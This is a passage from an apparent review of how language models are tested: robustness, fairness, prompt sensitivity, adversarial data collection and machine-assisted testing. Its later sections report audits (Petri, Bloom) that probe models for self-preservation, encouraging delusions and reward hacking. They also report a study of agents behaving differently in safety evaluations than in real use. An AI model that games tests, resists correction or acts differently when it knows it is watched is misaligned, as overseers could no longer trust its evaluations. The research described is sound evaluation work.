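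Models could also rank differently on fairness. On HellaSwag, a Cohere model scored 81.1%, about a point above TNLG. After the changes to dialect, names and gender, the Cohere model scored 66% and TNLG 67.8%.

On toxicity detection, OPT was 51.3% accurate on comments that mention Black people and 50.8% accurate on comments that mention White people, about the same as guessing. Its robustness was 8.8% on the first group and 24.3% on the second. Someone who guessed separately on two versions of each comment would get both right 25% of the time, which is close to the second robustness figure. The first is much lower, which suggests that the alterations systematically pushed OPT towards the opposite answer. This shows instability, but the 42-point gap between accuracy and robustness doesn't mean that OPT would be only 8.8% accurate on comments with typos. A model that always answered "toxic"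 on the original comments and "not toxic" on the altered ones would have a robustness of zero, but it would be about 50% accurate on each version of a balanced set.

The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied by task. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, although both involve multiple choice and common sense. Accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a model's confidence can be trusted on a new task. Surprisingly, models with better fairness scores tended to show more gender bias in the text they wrote.

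### Equal prompts and fair comparisons

To compare models on equal terms, Liang and colleagues gave every model the same kind of prompt, usually with five solved examples before the question. They ran each test three times with different examples. They kept the wording simple because they wanted developers to build models that respond to ordinary language without needing special phrases for each model.

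Most models' scores varied little between the three runs, but there were exceptions. OpenAI's older davinci model scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 on the same set of questions from Google searches when only the solved examples changed. Scores also depended on how the prompt was worded. With one prompt format, Anthropic's model reached 67.3% on that dataset, while BLOOM, an open model, fell from about 60% to 8.5%.

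The format of multiple-choice questions had the largest effects. HELM either showed the model all the options together, as in an exam, or paired the question with each option separately and checked which pair the model assigned the highest probability. It used the second method both with and without an adjustment for how probable the option was on its own. The table gives accuracy on OpenBookQA.

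| Method | OPT | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Options separately | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Options separately, with adjustment | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| All options together | 30.9% | 69.6% |

The two models score the same with the first method but almost 39 points apart with the last. With each model's best method, Anthropic's would lead by 11 points. Testing models under identical conditions can therefore be unfair to a model that would do well under others. Liang and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that developers declare how others should test their models.

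It is reasonable for HELM to use ordinary wording, since most users don't search for the perfect prompt, but its default prompt is only one ordinary wording among many. Changing the prompt's format sometimes moved scores by far more than the 5 to 10 points usually lost to typos, dialect and names, yet HELM's robustness score doesn't include format changes. A tester who wants to know how a model will perform with different users should vary the instructions as well as the questions.

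*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers typically run HELM and similar benchmarks with a single fixed prompt. It tests alternatives within HELM, including requests for step-by-step reasoning, chosen examples and automatically improved instructions, and weighs their benefits against their cost. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes HELM as especially influential in promoting standard comparisons, but cites surveys from 2024 that found mismatched test conditions and incomplete reporting were still widespread.

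### What the benchmark leaves out

Liang and colleagues stress that their robustness score covers only local changes, meaning small alterations to examples already in the dataset. A high score is some evidence that a model will handle misspelt film reviews, but no direct evidence that it will handle medical notes, or reviews by people who write very differently from the dataset's reviewers.

Liang and colleagues considered broader tests and explained why they left them out. To measure how a model performs on a new source of text or a new mix of subgroups, a tester needs labels that identify the groups and information about the training data, which developers often keep private. HELM compares groups where such labels exist, as in the dialect example, but most of its datasets have none. Adaptive attacks, like the adversarial attacks in Robustness Gym, need too many queries to run on 30 models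 and 42 scenarios. They thought that having people write examples against a live model, as on Dynabench, was very relevant but hard to do at this scale.

These decisions are reasonable for a project designed to treat every model alike, but they narrow what "robustness" means. A company can't use HELM's score to judge how its spam filter would do against adaptive attacks.

Liang and colleagues also published a long list of uses and users that HELM doesn't cover, including languages other than English, medical and financial text, customer service, older people, and people who speak English as a second language. The list is one of the best features of HELM's design because it shows others where to work next, but it doesn't reduce the risk for anyone in a missing group. They left out other languages because most of the models they tested were built for English. For some groups, such as older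 writers, few if any datasets existed.

Relying on existing datasets causes other problems. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* points out that HELM runs existing benchmarks under one procedure but doesn't create new questions or systematically cover the skills within a subject. Its scores are therefore only as good as the datasets it includes. On the two summarisation datasets, for example, Liang and colleagues found that automatic scores largely failed to reflect differences in quality that they could see.

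Public test questions can also end up in training data, by accident or on purpose. Liang and colleagues couldn't check for this in most of the 30 models, so they reported the few cases that developers had disclosed. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks (2025)* shows how easily someone could cheat. The researchers trained models of under 250 million parameters, tiny by current standards, directly on the test sets of a later, smaller version of HELM. They describe this as a deliberate worst case that most developers are unlikely to imitate. They examined only the main performance scores and left open how easily someone could manipulate the calibration, fairness, bias and toxicity scores in the same way.

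### One project, many leaderboards

Running the full benchmark took between 540 and 4,200 processor hours for each of the ten open models, and an altered copy of every example adds another set of queries. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) used HELM in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* to study how to reduce the computing without making the results unreliable.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), where HELM began, also moved towards smaller benchmarks. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version with ten scenarios for testing general capabilities. CRFM later made HELM Capabilities and HELM Safety its two main leaderboards. It used the same software for other projects, including MedHELM for medical tasks and versions for images and audio. Separate leaderboards are easier to run and understand, but they weaken the original idea of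 measuring many properties on the same task. A model's safety score on one set of prompts doesn't show how safely it behaves on the tasks used to measure its capability.

The tests with altered inputs became less prominent. In an earlier description of the software, Liang and colleagues listed such alterations among its main features. The later list in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* still includes efficiency, bias and toxicity, but not alterations. The code may still exist, and a later project, ToRR, specifically concerns robustness in reasoning about tables. But a HELM leaderboard may no longer include robustness or fairness scores like those of 2022, so it is worth checking which metrics Lite, Safety, Capabilities or MedHELM reports before using it for that purpose.

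The Arabic leaderboard of December 2025 shows how much HELM's method had changed. In *HELM Arabic*, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry describe seven existing Arabic benchmarks and rank models by their mean score. One of the seven tests safety and trustworthiness, but they describe no tests with typos, dialect changes or other altered inputs, and they don't explain why. Cost may be one reason. HELM's original alterations were also written for English, so an Arabic version would have needed new rules for spelling, names and dialects.

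The leaderboard covers a language other than English, which fills one of the gaps HELM's creators listed in 2022. The researchers produced it with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. That is a conflict of interest, although anyone can inspect the prompts and answers and repeat the tests.

The Arabic tests also show a newer difficulty in comparing models under equal conditions, because many recent models can reason at length before answering. Mai and colleagues turned this feature off where they could and excluded models that always use it. This put the remaining models on equal terms, but the ranking doesn't show how they perform with reasoning on, which is how many people would use them for hard questions.

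In the first version, the software left out the passage from questions about a passage in two of the benchmarks. Because every model is tested under the same conditions, an error like this affects them all, so comparing the models wouldn't reveal it. Open code makes such errors easier to find and fix. Correcting this one changed some scores slightly.

### The end of active development

Liang and colleagues intended HELM to be a "living benchmark", to which they and others would keep adding scenarios, metrics and models. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, active development ended on 1 June 2026. The code and leaderboards remain available, and volunteers maintain the software as time allows. They still fix significant bugs but will add no new features or leaderboard evaluations. The correction to the Arabic leaderboard appeared two days after active development ended.

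Outsiders can still contribute widely used models and scenarios to the code, so a researcher can test a new model privately and publish the results elsewhere. But the official leaderboards will no longer be a single place where one team tests the leading models under the same conditions, which is what made HELM valuable in 2022. Models released after the cut-off won't appear there, so the top entry may already not be the best current model, and soon it won't be.

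Old results will also become harder to repeat. Many scenarios and models depend on outside services, and according to the policy, companies may change these or withdraw models. The prompts and answers from 2022 remain public, so researchers can still analyse them for the original 30 models, but they can't test a new kind of alteration on a model that its owner has withdrawn.

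## Who decides what is tested, and what each choice misses

The four projects differ in who or what determines the tests. CheckList relies on a person who knows the task to list the behaviours that matter. In Robustness Gym, the choice depends largely on the available data. Dynabench leaves the choice to people who are trying to make the model fail. HELM applies the same published list of uses and metrics to every model.

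Each choice has a good argument in its favor. A tester may know rules that appear in no dataset, such as which complaints a company must answer within a day. Real data contain messages that nobody would think to invent. An opponent who almost fools a model can revise the input and try again. A published list of tests stops developers from reporting only the ones their models pass.

### One complaint assistant, four tests

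Suppose an online household appliance shop uses a language model to handle complaints. The model sends each message to one of four queues (refunds, deliveries, repairs or urgent safety) and drafts a reply. Staff have sorted 5,000 old complaints by hand, and the model's choice of queue matches theirs for 94% of them.

A CheckList tester might start with negation and write the template "The {APPLIANCE} didn't {HAZARD}, it just arrived late", with hazards such as "catch fire" and "give off smoke". All these messages belong in the deliveries queue. If the assistant sends 60% of them to the safety queue, the tester has found that it reacts to alarming words and ignores the negation. The same tester could easily miss an urgent message such as "The plug on my new kettle smells of fish" if they don't know that overheating electrical parts can give off a fishy smell.

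With Robustness Gym, the developer sorts the 5,000 old complaints by length and product, then scores the assistant on them again after adding typos. Accuracy is 76% on messages of more than 300 words, in which customers often describe several problems. The collection probably includes some complaints about fishy smells. But if the staff also missed the danger, they filed those complaints under repairs, and the assistant is marked correct when it does the same.

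For a Dynabench round, the shop pays people to write complaints that the assistant mishandles. One writes "Thanks for the free indoor barbecue" about a toaster that caught fire, and the assistant replies that it is glad the customer is enjoying the purchase. Another draft reply gives customers 14 days to return a faulty fridge when the shop allows 30. The writers don't know the shop's policy, so they don't notice the error.

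In a HELM-style comparison, the shop tests five commercial models on the same public datasets, including one of bank customers' queries. The most accurate model turns out to be badly calibrated, so its confidence is a poor guide to which cases staff should check. The comparison misses that this model sends cheap broken items to repairs when the shop's policy is to refund them, because no public dataset contains that policy. HELM also lists customer service among the uses it doesn't cover.

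| | CheckList | Robustness Gym | Dynabench | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of test | One behaviour | One slice or altered dataset | One example written to fool the model | One scenario scored on one metric |
| Source of inputs | Templates, or real text with edits | Mostly existing datasets | People facing a live model | Existing public datasets |
| Source of correct answers | The tester's rule | The dataset's labels | The writer, checked by other people | The datasets' labels and reference answers |
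| Reported statistic | Failure rate | Accuracy on each slice | Validated model error rate (vMER) | Score on each metric, and mean win rate |
| People needed | A few testers who know the task | A developer who can program | Many writers and checkers | A central research team |
| Blind spot | Behaviours nobody listed | Unrecorded groups and wrong labels | Errors the writers don't try for or can't recognise | Uses and users without a dataset |

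The source of correct answers matters as much as the source of inputs. The shop already had messages about fishy smells, but nobody involved knew the right answer to them. An hour with an electrician might have supplied that answer, which collecting more complaints would not have done.

Using all four methods would reduce the gaps, but someone would still have to decide where to begin. Goel and colleagues call this the paradox of choice and admit they have no general solution. Testers may also lack ideas more than tools, since most of the benefit in CheckList's controlled user study came from a list of things to test. Several researchers have therefore tried to get test ideas from machines.

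### A language model proposes and a person chooses

The best-tested attempt is AdaTest, described in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022). Ribeiro had led the work on CheckList two years earlier. In AdaTest, OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 writes the test sentences, and a person decides which are valid.

The person starts with a few tests on one topic. AdaTest puts about seven into a prompt, usually with the ones closest to failure near the end, where they influence GPT-3 most. It collects 25 to 150 new sentences from GPT-3, runs them through the model under test and shows the person the most likely failures. The person keeps the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics, and AdaTest draws on these tests for the next prompt. After several rounds, the suggestions tend towards sentences that the model under test gets wrong and the person considers relevant.

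Microsoft's sentiment service passed CheckList's simple fairness tests, such as "I am a black woman". Starting from those tests, AdaTest quickly found that the service rated "I am a racial minority" as negative. Later rounds added "I am a cancer survivor" and "I am hard of hearing". GPT-3 also generated a test that wrongly treated "I am tired of being silenced" as not negative, and the user rejected it.

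Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList by asking ten people who had worked in machine learning to use both. The participants looked for failures in Microsoft's service and in the text completions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, for eight minutes at a time. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Some were on topics where CheckList's published tests had found almost none. For instance, the service got "I really liked this place" right but rated "I really like this place" neutral.

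In a second study, 24 Americans with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative, looked for acceptable political statements that Google Jigsaw's Perspective would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with an interface like Dynabench's. Everyone used the Dynabench-like interface first, so practice explains part of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for at most a factor of 2.5, which would leave a fourfold gain.

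Participants also wrote tests on behalf of the other political side. Independent raters from that side accepted these only about half as often as tests by people who shared their views. Testers from different groups are therefore still needed even with machine assistance, so the shop shouldn't ask its young staff to imagine how pensioners complain.

Both studies measured how fast people found failures within topics that the researchers had chosen. People who found five times as many failing sentences did not necessarily find five times as many kinds of fault. Some evidence suggests that AdaTest also increases variety, but it comes from only one person. A bilingual speaker looking for gender errors in a translation system found 32 with AdaTest and 4 without it, and the sentences found with AdaTest covered about twice as many subjects.

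A case study from a large software company shows more clearly what the person contributes. A team there was building a model to spot tasks in emails and had already used GPT-3 to generate extra training data. Ribeiro and Lundberg scored the model on two new datasets using F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| With the team's own GPT-3 examples | 65.6 | 66.0 |
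| With examples from a few hours of AdaTest | 77.3 | 76.5 |

GPT-3 wrote sentences in both cases, so the further gain of about 11 points probably came from aiming those sentences at the model's current errors and having a person check each round.

Repeated rounds of testing are important because fixing one fault can cause another. After one sentiment model learnt that neutral statements about immigration are not negative, it rated "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. The next round exposed this error. On PAWS, a difficult set of question pairs, training on CheckList's templates lowered a model's accuracy from 44.4% to 32.9%, while training on AdaTest's examples raised it to 53.8%.

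Ribeiro and Lundberg stopped when new failures became hard to find, but that is poor evidence that few remained. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) took a question-pair model they had debugged this way and quickly found about five more types of bug in each concept it examined. The earlier search may have stalled simply because GPT-3 kept producing variations on what it had been shown. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a successor, AdaTest++, which has a separate section for suggesting new topics. That seems sensible, since testers can't find failures in a topic they never open.

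### Finding weak groups without naming them first

A Robustness Gym user has to define a group before scoring it. Slice discovery algorithms work in the opposite direction, starting from the model's errors and looking for what they have in common. One of the best known is Domino, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*. It first converts each input into a list of numbers, its position, such that inputs with similar meanings lie close together. It then looks for groups that give a high value, summed over the possible groups for each example, to

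P(group) · P(position | group) · [P(correct answer | group) · P(model's answer | group)]^γ

A higher value of the setting γ favours groups in which the model makes the same kind of mistake, and a lower value favours groups of similar inputs. Finally, Domino searches a long list of phrases for the one that best describes each group.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on 1,235 cases with a known weak group, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the group in only 36% of cases, though that was 12 points more than earlier methods. It did worst relative to simpler methods when a model relied on a shortcut, which is where it would be most useful. In those cases, sorting photographs by their correct and predicted labels worked better than Domino's grouping.

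A group of errors is also of little use until somebody works out what the errors have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 computer science students looked at sets of 20 photographs and described the kind of picture a model seemed to fail on. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on other photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points below the model's average for that type of object.

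| Source of the 20 photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery algorithm | 49% |
| Randomly chosen errors | 35% |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. Three students described each set, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the sets that the algorithms produced.

More surprisingly, a description that fitted most of the pictures was no more likely to be right. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the algorithms' sets overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this may be because an algorithm that looks for errors can pick out the few snowy photographs on which the model failed and leave out the many on which it succeeded, which makes snow look like the cause. Such an explanation needs a second test on new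 examples, as does a low score on a small slice.

Neither study used text, so the percentages may not carry over to complaints. But slice discovery would surely still be limited by its need for recorded errors, and the shop's staff had recorded none for the fishy smells.

### Automated audits of frontier models

Current models hold long conversations and use other software, so testing one behaviour can require inventing a whole situation. When Anthropic released its auditing tool Petri in October 2025, it argued that there are now far more behaviours to check than researchers can test by hand.

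In Petri, an auditor model invents a situation and plays the user and any software involved, a target model responds, and a judge model scores the conversation. Each audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the auditor can normally go back to an earlier point and try something else, much as a Dynabench writer tries again after a failed attempt.

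Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) included 181 seed instructions. Two auditor models each ran every seed once, producing 362 conversations per target, and three judge models scored each conversation, giving 1,086 scores per target. People still choose the subjects, while models do nearly everything else. Anthropic describes brainstorming as the most time-consuming part of writing seeds, and asks outsiders to contribute more. It also warns that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". The seed library plays the same role as CheckList's list of capabilities and has the same weakness.

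Bloom, a companion tool, measures one behaviour in depth. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom writes the scenarios, plays them out and scores them from 1 to 10. Its main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) compared 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and encouraging a user's delusions. They say this took only a few days.

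To check Bloom, the researchers instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as growing steadily more cheerful during a conversation. Bloom distinguished these models from unaltered ones for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed just as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour that somebody has described, but no evidence that it would find one nobody had thought of, because the researchers used the same description to create each behaviour and to search for it.

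Bloom is also unsuited to checking facts, and Gupta and colleagues advise against using it for this because the judge may not know the correct answer. A judge that had never seen the shop's returns policy would accept the 14-day deadline, as the paid writers did.

Background material given to the auditor can also change the result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test for reward hacking, in which a coding model uses an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. They ran 20 audits for nearly every combination of auditor, target and background material. Giving the auditor some real software lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10 in one pairing of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Giving it records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the average score in all four pairings, in one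 case from 1.7 to 6.1.

Most of that rise remained when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract, without any records, so the researchers' short description of their own test was apparently enough to give the auditor a better idea for a test. The effect disappeared when Slater and colleagues framed the behaviour differently, and they found no consistent effect for two other behaviours. A low Petri score may therefore mean that the target behaves well, or only that the auditor didn't come up with a good test.

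Anthropic has since passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Anthropic has also combined Petri with Bloom and added an option to test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it runs with in real use. For the shop, this would mean testing the assistant in the form customers use.

### Whether machines repeat their own blind spots

A language model might write tests that suit its own abilities, just as the people who wrote SNLI left traces of their habits in it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, using translation into English from four languages with little training text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, and all three models translated every text. The model that had written a text then graded its translations, and each model ranked itself first.

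The researchers measured the bias in places on the three-model ranking:

bias = (model's average rank on its own test) − (its average rank on the other models' tests)

A negative number means a model does better on its own test. They also had an independent program grade the translations, to separate the effect of writing from the effect of grading.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
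|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the test only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Model writes the test and grades it | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

For Claude, most of the bias came from grading, but for GPT-4.1 most of it came from the choice of texts. Independent grading therefore reduces the bias but doesn't make the test neutral.

Part of the cause seems to be that models avoid what they can't do. When Gemini had to supply a translation with each text it wrote in Bemba, a language of Zambia, the error score for translations of its texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73. The score changed much less for the other two models. Each model's texts also resembled one another, even across topics, although the prompt asked for variety. Selecting more varied texts reduced the bias, but not equally for every model. Xu and colleagues chose these languages because differences between the models are easier to see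 in them, so the bias is probably smaller for English complaints. *Silencer* (2025) had already described the same kind of bias in machine-written benchmarks and traced it to several causes.

Tests written by models can also leave gaps in coverage, which is a slightly different problem from bias in a ranking. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi and Luo, 2026) looked for such gaps in 14,320 tests that four language models had written for ordinary software. Like human programmers, the models concentrated on normal inputs and neglected unusual values and errors. They did poorly on extreme cases unless they could infer them directly from the code. Nearly a fifth of the tests failed to run successfully, and 15.6% of the failures involved a wrong expected answer. Software tests are only an analogy for language tests, but the pattern fits the complaint assistant well. A model asked for complaints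 about dangerous appliances will probably mention fire, smoke and electric shocks. It may leave out the fishy smell until someone asks how customers describe a danger they haven't recognised.

Different models also miss different things. In Bloom's test of growing cheerfulness, the altered model and the original differed by about 6 points when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but by only 1 when GPT-5 ran them. Gupta and colleagues found GPT-5 better at simulating complex technical settings. Using several models to write tests therefore widens coverage, provided they don't all miss the same things.

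If two testers work separately, the shop can roughly estimate how many kinds of failure both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 kinds and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, and together they have found 25, so about five remain. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It assumes that the testers work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Two language models trained on similar text will tend to find the same failures, which makes the estimate too low. A language model and an employee who has answered complaints for years would be a better pair.

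## Whether failures on constructed inputs predict failures in use

In the complaint assistant example, the assistant failed on 60% of template-generated messages such as "The kettle didn't catch fire, it just arrived late". Few customers would deny a fire when complaining about a late delivery. If one message in 2,000 contains such a denial, the fault lowers the assistant's accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. The four projects also differ in how much weight they give to such failures. CheckList and Dynabench rely most on constructed inputs, and HELM relies least.

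Testers who construct inputs can reply that ordinary data can't cover rare cases. To collect 100 real denials at that rate, the shop would have to read about 200,000 messages. A template produces 100 in a minute and keeps the rest of the sentence the same, so the tester also learns what caused a failure. The cause may matter more than the particular sentence because it can lead to other errors. An assistant that reacts to alarming words will probably also misfile a complaint that a toaster is a shocking pink. Some systems, such as spam filters, also face people who deliberately look for weak points.

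The main objection to constructed inputs is that nobody knows how often they, or anything like them, occur in use. Odd wording can also cause a failure by itself, in which case the failure is weak evidence about the behaviour being tested. Kiela and colleagues concede that Dynabench could make unnatural text more common, since the setting is artificial and crowdworkers don't represent the general population. They recommend testing on both adversarial and naturally collected examples.

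### When an edit changes the right answer

A failure on an altered input counts only if the expected answer is still correct. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) checked this for automatic attacks on five tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The attacks replaced words, added typos or rearranged sentences to make BERT and RoBERTa models fail. The researchers discarded examples that didn't make all their target models fail, and those in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original label.

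The table shows the share of originally correct answers that the attacks turned into errors, averaged over the attacks. The second column covers only examples that passed every filter.

| Task | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis (SST-2) | 63.5% | 6.5% |
| Question pairs (QQP) | 42.3% | 2.0% |
| Inference (MultiNLI) | 65.5% | 3.8% |
| Inference (RTE) | 71.4% | 6.9% |
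| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 64.3% | 3.9% |

Wang and colleagues' own breakdown doesn't support their conclusion that around 90% of the attacks' examples change the meaning or mislead people. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them, and an example removed because it fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be valid. People disagreed about 30% to 40% of the examples they did read and chose a different label for another 20% to 30%, so 50% to 70% of those examples were unusable, which is still a poor result.

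That range may not hold for attacks in general. If an edit changes the right answer, every good model will give the new answer and so appear to have been fooled. Keeping only the examples that fool all the models therefore raises the share of faulty ones. The limit on changed words lowers that share by removing the heaviest edits. The success rates after filtering are also too low for an attack on a single model, because an example was kept only if it fooled several models. The true rate for valid attacks must lie between the rates in the two columns.

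Invalid edits distort a measured failure rate in a predictable way. Suppose a task has two possible answers, an edit changes the right one in a share *v* of cases, and the model's true failure rate is *f*. If the scoring still uses the old answers, then

measured failure rate = (1 − v) · f + v · (1 − f)

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 65.5% of an attack's examples were valid, so *v* is 34.5%. A model that never makes a mistake would then have a measured failure rate of 34.5%, and a model that is wrong 10% of the time would have a measured rate of 37.6%. The measured difference between them is about 3 points, although the real difference is 10.

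HELM's typos and missing capitals are less likely to cause false alarms than the synonym swaps in Robustness Gym. On sentiment, agreement between the crowdworkers before filtering was 0.50 for typos (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) but only 0.20 to 0.24 for attacks that replace words with similar ones. Part of the 15-point drop that Goel and colleagues measured after swapping synonyms may therefore come from changed meanings.

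Human checks also miss some errors. One published example from the finished benchmark began as a pair of questions asking whether someone can learn MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 and at 24. The attack changed the first to "You can learn MMA at 24?", but the official answer is still that the two questions differ, so a model that sensibly treats them as the same is marked wrong.

Many of the failures are nevertheless real. The best model, DeBERTa, averaged 60.9 on the finished benchmark, which also includes handwritten tests, compared with 92.7 on ordinary GLUE. BERT averaged 33.7, compared with 85.8. On the filtered attacks, a randomly chosen crowdworker agreed with the majority 85% to 92% of the time. As with Adversarial NLI, selecting the examples lowers the models' scores, but people could still answer most of them.

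### A randomised test of adversarial questions

Valid examples can still be unlike anything that users write. To find out what difference a model in the loop makes, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three worked from the same pool of Wikipedia passages and earned $0.75 for five questions, and the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The study collected more than 150,000 questions. Because the workers were assigned at random and the passages came from the same pool, any systematic difference between the groups' questions must come from the model and its bonus.

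For BERT, the researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions from each passage. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random sample of all the questions written to fool BERT, successful or not. The third was a random sample of ordinary questions. They did the same for ELECTRA, then trained several models on each set and tested them on earlier adversarial questions and on 12 outside datasets.

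The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for RoBERTa. The averages are simple means of the published scores.

| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on any questions written against BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Adversarial, written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| DROP (outside, but also adversarial) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
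| SQuAD (outside) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (outside) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA (outside) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| Average of all 12 outside sets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Adversarial training data helped on adversarial tests and usually hurt elsewhere. RoBERTa did worse on 11 of the 12 outside sets when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions. The exception, DROP, was built with a model in the loop. For BERT, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of the 12 sets, and by more than 10 points on six of those. The result is more convincing because Kiela led Dynabench and the study used its interface.

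Most of the harm came from discarding the questions that the model answered correctly. RoBERTa lost 5.9 points on average when trained only on questions the model got wrong, but 1.3 when trained on a random selection of all the questions. The DROP results make both average losses smaller. Without them, the losses are 7.3 and 2.6 points.

In validation sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", but only 50 of those that fooled BERT did. Questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about other things. One asked for the number one digit less than the largest number in the passage. A model's error rate on questions collected this way is a poor guide to how often it will fail readers who want to know when something happened.

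Bartolo and colleagues had found a similar pattern a year earlier. They trained RoBERTa on separate sets of 10,000 questions and measured its F1 score on SQuAD. Training on ordinary SQuAD questions gave 82.8. Questions written against stronger models resembled ordinary ones less, and the score fell from 80.0 with the weak BiDAF model to 75.1 with BERT and 72.1 with RoBERTa itself.

The loss disappeared when they added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set. RoBERTa then scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on SQuAD, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone. Its score on questions written against RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to 45.9 when the added questions had also been written against RoBERTa. A developer can therefore train on adversarial examples without harming ordinary performance, if the training set also includes ordinary examples. Kaushik and colleagues found that combining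 the two helped less on their outside datasets.

Bartolo and colleagues also found that some failures are specific to one trained copy of a model. By design, the original BERT answered none of the questions in its adversarial set exactly right. When they retrained BERT on the same data with different random starting values, it answered 19.7% of them exactly right. RoBERTa went from zero to 15.7%. Retraining a model may therefore remove some of the faults testers found and introduce others they have not seen.

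### What would show that a test predicts use

Both experiments concern what models learn from constructed examples. But a developer choosing between two finished models needs to know whether the one that fails less often on constructed tests will make fewer mistakes with real users.

In Miller and colleagues' tests, held-out accuracy on SQuAD predicted fairly well which models would do best on new sources of text. A constructed test is useful for choosing a model only if it improves on that prediction. Such tests clearly measure something different from held-out accuracy, since ELECTRA had the highest GLUE score of the six standard models that Wang and colleagues tested but came fifth on their adversarial version. Whether this difference has anything to do with real use is an open question.

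CheckList provides weak evidence that failures on constructed inputs may be poor predictors of failures in use. RoBERTa was only 2.4 points ahead of BERT on real film-review sentences containing a negation, but 78 points ahead on the template with negation at the end. Two models are far too few to establish a pattern, and the real sentences contain many kinds of negation, not just the kind in the template.

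A proper study would take many models for one task and fix the constructed tests in advance. The researchers would then collect a random sample of real messages from after the models' training and have people label them without seeing any model's answer. They could fit the equation

accuracy in use = a + b · (held-out accuracy) + c · (constructed-test score)

and check whether *c* is reliably above zero. If the constructed score had a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy in use after allowing for held-out accuracy, about 85 models would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Related models share faults, so in practice the study would need more. It should also compare matching behaviours, for instance whether the models that fail negation templates are the ones that misread real negations. Otherwise a test could predict well simply because better models do better at everything.

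Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, can now be compared with real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in production. They looked at how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, and matched test situations with real ones that called for a comparable decision. All six models did worse in the tests, which therefore overstated how often the agents would fail in use.

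The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its real purpose changed success rates substantially, and telling them a false purpose moved the rates in the opposite direction. An agent that misunderstands an artificial situation can evidently fail for reasons that wouldn't arise in a real one.

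### Models that recognise a test

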